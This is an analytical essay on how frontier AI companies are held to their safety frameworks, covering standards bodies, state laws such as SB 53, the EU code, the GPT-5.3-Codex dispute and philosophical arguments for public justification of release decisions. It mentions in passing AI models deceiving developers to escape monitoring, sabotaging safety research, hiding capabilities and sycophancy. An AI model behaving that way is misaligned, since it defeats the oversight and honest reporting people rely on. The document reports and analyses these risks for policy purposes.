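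The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also looks at companies' conduct. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts reads public evidence and companies' answers to a survey, then gives letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much smarter than people. The grades are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on who is on the panel, and companies that answer the survey give the panel more evidence to reward. The institute also wants governments to restrict the most advanced AI, so it has an interest in the results, just as companies do when they assess themselves.

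### Standards written by committee

In many industries, companies follow technical standards that a committee has agreed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI. National standards bodies send experts to write a draft, which is circulated for comments. Each country then gets one vote. The process often takes about three years. Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies over universities and campaign groups.

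The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning it covers how an organisation runs itself. To get a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has a policy on AI, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks regularly and corrects its mistakes. The auditor does not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the standard does not set a maximum level of risk. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but a year later the standard did not require it to keep its promise to pause.

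The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI law. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and sent the first draft, on quality management, out for public comment that October. These standards mainly concern risky uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, so they will not settle how much danger a frontier model is allowed to pose.

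The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works more openly, and published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Companies can use the framework as they like, and NIST does not certify them. NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which is closer to what companies' own frameworks cover, was in its second public draft by January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum can publish faster because its members are the developers. That also makes its reports a good source on what companies can do, but a standard is a weak check on companies when only they have to agree to it.

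A committee makes it much harder for one company to drop a rule when it becomes inconvenient. The rule may still be weak, because members may agree only on what they all already do. A committee would also have struggled to keep up with a threshold that Anthropic revised three times in five months. Companies should keep developing the tests and safeguards, which change quickly and depend on their knowledge, but someone else should decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a company may relax its rules.

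The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, leaves companies to measure risk and set safety standards themselves. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts would be useful, particularly after the summer's break-ins, but each company can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate.

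## What must companies publish by law, and do they?

Three American states and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhaul in March 2026 that follows California's law closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law's main duties start in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state with such a law.

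In Europe, the AI Act regulates the providers of the most advanced models. They can comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

### Four sets of rules

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year has to publish a safety framework. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses and supported languages. Because the definition is based on computing operations, an equally dangerous model trained with fewer of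 them could fall outside it. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year.

The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same definition. Information from a model doesn't count if people can find much the same information from a source other than AI models of this general kind, so a company can't discount the risk because a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

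SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the risks from using its own models internally. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that already publishes a system card can include this information there instead of producing a separate document.

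Some information goes only to officials. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The public could learn that a model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, but not which company had built the model.

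New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), differs in a few places. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements. That power may matter more than the law's present wording, because the office could ask for better disclosure without a new law.

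From 2028, Illinois will also require developers to have an independent firm audit them every year. Neither of the other states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with any cuts the law permits. The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. The table uses this version for Illinois.

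The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers providers' duties for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chapter's drafters still assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

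| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What the public gets | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results for each new model | Same, with a detailed framework | Same as California, plus the auditor's report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
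| What only officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York | Full framework and model reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| What the company may cut from public documents | Material it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
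| Reasons for releasing a model | Not required | Not required | Not required | Detailed justification, for officials |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million, and a smaller share from larger companies. New York's March amendment cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company may fear the fine less than a public finding that it broke the law.

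The rules also differ on what counts as an incident. In the three states, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would be excluded. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model led to, even if no one is hurt.

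### Who gets the reasons

California requires large developers to publish reasons in two situations. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. If it redacts a published document, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It doesn't have to explain why it considered a model safe enough to release.

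A company might satisfy the duty to summarise by reporting that it tested a model for help with biological weapons, that the results were below its threshold and that one outside firm took part. Readers still wouldn't know why the company trusted the test or whether the outside firm agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish far more than this in their system cards, so the state laws mainly affect companies that would otherwise publish very little.

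The EU code requires a signatory to write a model report before putting a model on the market. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report includes all the test results needed to understand the risk, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

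A signatory must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without cuts unless national security law requires them. It must publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

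Companies have a reasonable case for keeping part of the report confidential. Samples from a virology test could help an attacker, and officials who read several companies' reports can notice when one accepts weaker evidence than the others. But companies can often publish the safety margin and the conditions that would overturn the decision without causing harm. For example, a company could disclose that it would withdraw a model if users got past its safeguards more often than it had assumed, without describing how they did it.

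### Holding companies to their own words

None of the state laws sets a maximum level of risk or specifies which tests a company must run. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine a company for not following its framework. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

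The design lets companies revise their tests as models change, and legislators don't have to set thresholds they are poorly placed to choose. The EU code sets a higher minimum. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods and define measurable levels of risk. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, though they propose the criteria themselves.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Suppose one company writes that five outside biologists will test every model for 200 hours, and another writes that it consults outside experts where appropriate. If both then release a model after one biologist has tested it for an afternoon, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

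Supporters of these laws can reply that outsiders can check a public promise, and that a company now risks a fine for breaking one. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify the change. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, so they can't safely make up for vague rules with confident claims. People inside a company can also check things that outsiders can't. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, but New York's law doesn't.

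The reply is right about promises companies have already made, but it doesn't give them a reason to make new ones. New York's demand for detail helps a little. Officials could do more by requiring every company to answer the same specific questions, such as which test results would have stopped a release. Readers could then see when a company had left out a difficult commitment, because the answer would be blank.

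### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The dispute was over what safeguards the framework then required. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

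The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards against misalignment. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because, he said, the law only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it.

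OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

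Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

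OpenAI's reading may match the framework's intent, since a model that can hack well but can't work alone for long is less able to cause harm on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that reported the model's results. A company that finds a rule ambiguous can settle its meaning before it knows which reading would allow a release. OpenAI also stated its conclusion more confidently than the evidence about autonomy justified.

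If OpenAI materially changed its framework rather than clarifying it, SB 53 would require it to publish a justification. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. So if OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, it might be protected against a charge of misleading the public but still face a fine for breaking its own rule.

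Only California's attorney general can bring such a case, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide what the wording meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of 10 February, the complaint had produced no official finding. The episode still gives some support to the argument for public promises, because a small group with no inside access compared two of OpenAI's documents and forced the company to defend its reading. It also shows that outsiders can do little if the attorney general stays silent.

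### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company's practices fit the new legal requirements. The earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where OpenAI goes beyond the law.

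OpenAI gives practical reasons for keeping the new document separate from its Preparedness Framework. The framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model. The new document also covers harmful manipulation, as the EU code does, though OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory.

The separation also changes which promises California can most easily enforce. For cyberattacks, the new framework's third tier describes almost the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the new framework leaves out the rule about halting development of a Critical model. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it has no rule tying high cybersecurity risk to safeguards against misalignment, the subject of the February dispute. It says only that OpenAI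 "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts.

If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework today, California would find it harder to argue that the company had violated its legal framework. The attorney general could still try, because the new document states that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". The state could also sue over a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company made it, but the good-faith exception would then apply. So the legal requirement that a company follow its own framework probably didn't cover the rule about halting development when OpenAI kept developing Astra in August after concluding that it might be Critical.

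OpenAI has not given legal exposure as a reason for the separation, and the order of events doesn't prove that the February dispute led to it. Any company with an ambitious policy and several new laws to satisfy might write a separate compliance document. This can protect the ambitious policy, because staff can set difficult goals without the company's lawyers treating each one as a possible source of fines. But readers may mistake the stricter document for the legally binding one.

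### What companies disclose

Two studies from 2025 measured what companies published before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, used 100 indicators to score how open 13 companies were about how they built their main models, what the models could do and how people used them. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five scored companies in the Frontier Model Forum finished in the middle. The researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from leading.

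The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much individual companies cut back, because the researchers added new indicators and scored some companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The low average is better evidence of poor disclosure than the drop is. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models. The state laws require little or no disclosure on these subjects, so full compliance would do little to raise the scores. A company can also score high without explaining its safety decisions well, because it can earn most of the points on other subjects.

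*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests. Each report gave useful details that the others left out, but none gave enough examples of the test questions or enough detail about the exact conditions under which the companies had tried to draw out the model's abilities. The sample is small, but the researchers chose the three from among the most detailed reports, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

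These omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI disclosed how much one of Astra's biology scores depended on how it counted refusals. A company that published only the lower figure could make the same model look comfortably below its threshold. None of the state laws explicitly requires companies to publish testing conditions or sample questions. The EU code requires companies to describe the conditions and provide samples of the model's answers, but in their report to the AI Office.

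### What Congress might change

A federal law could override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law displaces it. California and New York may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if it is about as strict or stricter. Under the version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed, the federal rule would also have to require comparable audits.

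The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft from two members of Congress of different parties, would give outside reviewers a larger role. The government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). How much the public learned would depend on whether it could read the audits, since a licensed auditor might see everything and publish only that a company had passed.

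Anthropic has been promoting its own bill, and Politico obtained a confidential draft and published it on 16 October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law cancelled the states' publication duties without replacing them, Anthropic might well go on publishing long system cards, as it did before any law required it, but the public would lose the most information from companies that publish only what the law requires.

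## Why would experts owe the public an explanation?

California can fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but the state's law doesn't require the company to explain why it released a model. The company may still owe the public that explanation. There are four arguments for this, from political philosophy, the philosophy of science, medical ethics and the practice of research, and none of them depends on explanations making people trust companies more.

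### Power that people can check

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it properly. He calls this the publicity requirement. He is mainly concerned with opaque computer systems that help decide who gets bail, credit or a visa, but his premises are about power in general:

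1. Some people can shape the lives of others who have no similar control over them.
2. This is normally permissible only if the powerful keep to known rules, answer for what they do, and have authorisation from the community they have power over.
3. They meet these conditions only if members of that community can tell that they do.
4. Members can't tell unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

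Therefore the powerful owe the community an explanation.

The third premise is the least obvious. Lazar defends it with a story about a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but can't prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. He also thinks that people who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. That seems too strong, but the argument doesn't need it, because people can't hold a company to its rules if they can't tell whether it followed them.

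A company would have to be able to explain any of its decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but it would not have to explain every one. Where publication would help people abuse a system, Lazar would let the powerful explain themselves in confidence to the public's representatives, as an army does. An AI company could show its virology tests only to officials, for example. But a good justification for the outcome would not be enough, because people also need to know who decided, by what rules and on what evidence.

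Lazar argues that medicine is a poor guide to whether accuracy matters more than explanation in AI. Many people would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, but Lazar says that doctors can check a treatment in trials and mostly share their patients' interests. Nobody can run a trial to see how often a model causes a catastrophe, and a company that profits from a release has different interests from people who only bear the risk.

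A harder objection for Lazar is that AI companies are private. He distinguishes between power that people authorise others to use "in our name", "on our behalf" and "by our leave". Governments act in the public's name. Private bodies act on its behalf when they do a job that a public authority could have done, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law. Ordinary businesses act only by the public's leave. They must be able to show that they have permission, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply to them.

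The publicity requirement probably covers decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI about catastrophic risk, but not most of what they do, such as setting prices. Public bodies usually decide how much risk the public should bear, as HSE did for British nuclear power stations in 1992. AI companies decide how much risk of a pandemic is acceptable from their models largely because no regulator has. If a regulator set the limit, much of the duty to explain it would pass to the regulator.

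The argument is weaker for people in other countries. Lazar bases the duty to explain on a political community that authorises power, and Brazilians have authorised neither California's legislature nor the companies it regulates. One could conclude that the companies owe Brazilians nothing, or that the companies have no right to put Brazilians at risk. The publicity requirement alone doesn't settle which conclusion is right.

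### When is the evidence good enough?

Lazar's argument would apply even to experts who dealt only in facts, but a much older argument starts from the claim that no expert can. Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

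Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Applied to a model, the argument goes like this:

1. No test can prove that a model is safe enough, so somebody has to decide when the evidence suffices.
2. How much evidence suffices depends on how bad a mistake would be.
3. How bad a mistake would be is partly a value judgement, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority over it.

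Experts should therefore disclose that value judgement to the people a mistake would hurt. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, but the point about authority and the duty to the public go beyond his argument.

Suppose two experts agree that releasing a model carries a 3% chance of serious harm, and both value its benefits at 1. The first thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad as the benefits are good. The expected harm is 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is more than 1, so this expert refuses to release the model. The second thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad, which makes the expected harm 0.6, and allows the release.

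One expert would release a model only if the chance of harm were below 1%, while another would accept anything below 5%. Neither has made a scientific mistake. If the estimate falls between those limits, more testing would end their disagreement only if it moved the estimate out of that range. If the company announces that "the evidence shows the model is safe enough", readers can't tell which expert's limit it used, although the company could tell them in one sentence.

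The standard objection, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject a claim. Here the experts would publish only the 3%. Rudner had already replied that reporting 3% means accepting the claim that the probability is 3%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who held that value judgements are necessary for deciding how to act but not for deciding what to believe. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

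Heather Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that value judgements come in long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted.

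A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless makes dioxins look safer and risks more cancer among the public, while one who treats them all as cancerous risks pointless regulation. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Officials who saw only the totals couldn't correct for how the pathologists had classified borderline slides.

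Companies that test models make similar choices. One was how to count Astra's refusals in a biology test. OpenAI published the score both ways, which let readers apply their own standard.

Even if Jeffrey is right, his objection doesn't help a company that wants to keep its reasons private. He thinks experts should give a probability to someone else, who then decides. AI companies usually estimate the risk and make the decision themselves, without publishing a probability or saying how they weighed the harm, so following his advice would mean telling the public more.

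### A fair way to disagree

After the two experts disclose their weights, someone still has to choose between 20 and 100. Health services face similar choices when they can't afford every treatment. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness, a framework for making these decisions. According to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, they first proposed it in a 1997 article about how insurers could limit care legitimately. They had private companies in mind from the start, so their argument avoids part of the difficulty with Lazar's.

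The first premise is that reasonable people disagree about who should get treatment first. They differ, for example, over how much priority to give the worst off and whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. Daniels (2000) recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries set up national commissions to write down principles, but the principles were too general and unclear to use. The second premise is that people who can't agree on principles can still accept a decision as legitimate if the process is fair. The third is that a process isn't fair if it keeps the reasons secret from people whose well-being depends on the outcome. Decision-makers therefore owe those people their reasons.

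Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for a fair process. The last column below applies them to AI.

| Condition | In health care | For the release of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Make the grounds for the decision public | Publish why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, as well as the test results |
| Relevance | Use reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant | Give reasons that people who bear the risk could accept, such as a benefit to patients, and not a revenue target |
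| Revision | Change decisions in light of new evidence and arguments | Let outsiders challenge the decision, answer them, and restrict or withdraw the model if they are right |
| Enforcement | Make sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions | Give someone outside the company the power to check this and act on it |

Companies such as Anthropic come closest to meeting the publicity condition, but do worse on the revision condition. Anthropic pays people who find ways around its safeguards, which lets them challenge a safeguard but not the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

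Under this framework, decision-makers develop principles by giving reasons case by case, so nobody has to settle the principles in advance. This suits a field where companies keep rewriting their thresholds. If a company had accepted a 2% risk last year because a model had large medical benefits, it would have to explain why it was accepting a 4% risk this year for a model with smaller benefits.

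Daniels also cites a study of committees that decided how to introduce new medical technologies. A single lay member on a cardiac committee was less effective than three on a cancer committee. An AI company that added one outsider to its safety committee might therefore gain little.

The relevance condition is the hardest to apply to AI. Daniels can ask whether a reason is relevant because everyone involved is supposed to share the goal of meeting a population's health needs fairly. AI companies and their critics share no such goal. Anthropic thinks careless rivals would probably go ahead even if it stopped, and it treats this as a serious reason to continue. Someone who thinks no company should build these models will reject that reason, and the two sides can't settle whether it is relevant without first settling that disagreement. This objection is weaker against the other three conditions.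 Publishing reasons, for example, is still useful because critics can't dispute a bad reason until the company publishes it.

### Finding mistakes

The last argument is more practical:

1. Companies make mistakes when they judge risk, and their own staff miss some of them.
2. Outsiders can find some of those mistakes, but only if they can see the reasoning.
3. A mistake that nobody finds could hurt many people outside the company.

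Therefore companies should publish their reasoning. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and the article suggests outside experts might have caught it, but that is a guess. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence. Mowshowitz could catch the inconsistency in its ratings because Anthropic had published them for each part of the risk.

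Mistakes can still be hard to find in a long document. In a guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, Luke Muehlhauser describes what he calls reasoning transparency. Readers of any analysis want to know, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To help them answer, he recommends that writers begin with their main conclusions, show which considerations mattered most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, or a hunch. In one of his own reports, he wrote that some cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

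A company that followed this advice might write that it was 80% confident that a model could not replace a rare weapons specialist. It might explain that it relied mainly on the opinion of five biologists who had read the model's plans, that the test scores had hardly affected the decision, and that it would change its mind if the model produced one original plan that worked in a laboratory. This one-page explanation would help most readers more than another fifty pages of scores.

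People who decide by feel, as Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing, can also practice reasoning transparency. When Muehlhauser estimated how likely various animals are to be conscious, he told readers that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition and only afterwards worked out which factors seemed to have influenced him. A company may have no better method for judging a new model, but if the scores didn't determine its decision, it can avoid presenting them as the basis for it.

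This argument justifies an explanation only when the mistakes it would expose matter enough to be worth the effort of writing it. Muehlhauser's most thorough example, a review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell, has 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. Open Philanthropy itself decided that explaining nearly everything was the wrong goal for a funder, though it suits GiveWell, which exists to make recommendations to the public. An AI company that calls its model safe enough also wants the public to rely on its judgement, so in this respect it is more like GiveWell than a funder. Requiring explanations has a further drawback if it makes experts' judgement worse.

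The argument also doesn't show that the explanation has to be public. Twenty specialists who read a full report in confidence might find more mistakes than a million people who read a summary. But it is hard to know in advance who will notice a mistake, and no company had appointed Mowshowitz to look for one.

### Being able to object

People can fully understand a decision and still be unable to do anything about it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk argues that an explanation should help citizens contest power. She writes about algorithms that governments use and thinks two popular ways of explaining them don't do this.

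One way to explain a decision is to tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. If a child-protection algorithm had rated parents as dangerous, they might learn that they could keep their child by moving house or entering treatment. But the state would gain more control over their lives, and they would still not know whether the system was fair.

The other is to publish technical details, which mostly empowers the experts who can interpret them. Pamuk's example is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. According to Pamuk, officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

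She proposes a "system-level justification", in which the people responsible explain what a system is for, what they designed it to achieve, and who gains and loses from it. In Britain, the government used an algorithm to predict A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep overall results close to those of earlier years. The public could then connect those choices to the people they had hurt. Protests followed, and both the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant resigned.

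The explanation may deserve only part of the credit, since students could see their own grades without it. Explanation is more important for AI, because nobody can see that their chance of dying in a pandemic has gone up slightly.

Pamuk criticises Lazar for a "forensic" approach, which checks whether the powerful followed existing rules. The grading algorithm had proper authorisation, used consistent rules and broke no discrimination law, so she thinks it would have met his standards. Her criticism is a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants hidden value judgements on the public record so that citizens can object to them. But it applies strongly to AI companies, because a company that proves it followed its framework has shown only that it kept to rules it wrote itself.

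Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 has some of the strengths and weaknesses of Allegheny County's disclosures. It is long and often frank, but its main readers are specialists. A system-level justification would contain little that could help an attacker. It would explain why the company offered Fable to everyone, how many harmless biology questions it was willing to block to stop one dangerous request, who would benefit, who would bear the risk, and which executives were responsible.

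Pamuk admits that such explanations empower people only where they have effective ways to punish officials. Voters can't remove the chief executive of an AI company as they can a government, but they can press legislators to act, and customers and employees can leave. If none of these threats is serious, even an excellent explanation informs people without empowering them.

### Should researchers speak for themselves?

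A company's explanation may also hide disagreement among its own experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach debated AI safety in private for years. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) argue that many people who join AI companies to make AI safer privately think the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. They say many of these researchers would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and think they should say so publicly.

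Employees of several companies commented on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. One commenter who supported speaking out argued that policymakers doubt the danger partly because people inside the companies never say the world would be better off without the race. Warning of "risk" is much weaker than asking governments to stop everyone, including your own employer. The commenter thought that as few as 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

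A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued for discretion. The researcher thinks a ban is politically unrealistic, and asked critics to consider that silent researchers might honestly disagree with them before concluding that they were corrupt. Researchers who speak publicly might also lose the influence that lets them make a company safer from the inside. An internal memo might achieve more than public statements, which would probably have little effect because famous scientists have already given the same warnings and perhaps fewer than 50 employees out of thousands would join in.

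The researcher also said that large companies probably let only employees they trust not to cause embarrassing headlines give interviews, and that press offices often require the right to edit podcasts. An employee who ignored these limits would probably lose permission to speak to the media. The supporter replied that a researcher who is allowed to discuss technical progress in public, but not to add that the whole situation is reckless, helps to give people false reassurance, and that it would be better to resign and say why.

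Companies seem to differ in how freely employees can argue for a halt. One commenter who works on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote that a global halt lasting decades would be better than the present course, and reported facing little social backlash for saying such things at work. Another opposed a ban but wanted OpenAI and its rivals to let employees argue for one.

The arguments for explanation only partly apply to individual researchers. Lazar's requirement applies to people who hold power, and most researchers don't decide whether to release a model. The arguments about hidden values and mistakes do apply to a researcher's own technical work, such as how they scored a borderline answer. Whether governments should ban a technology is a political question, and expertise in testing models doesn't create an obvious duty to answer it in public.

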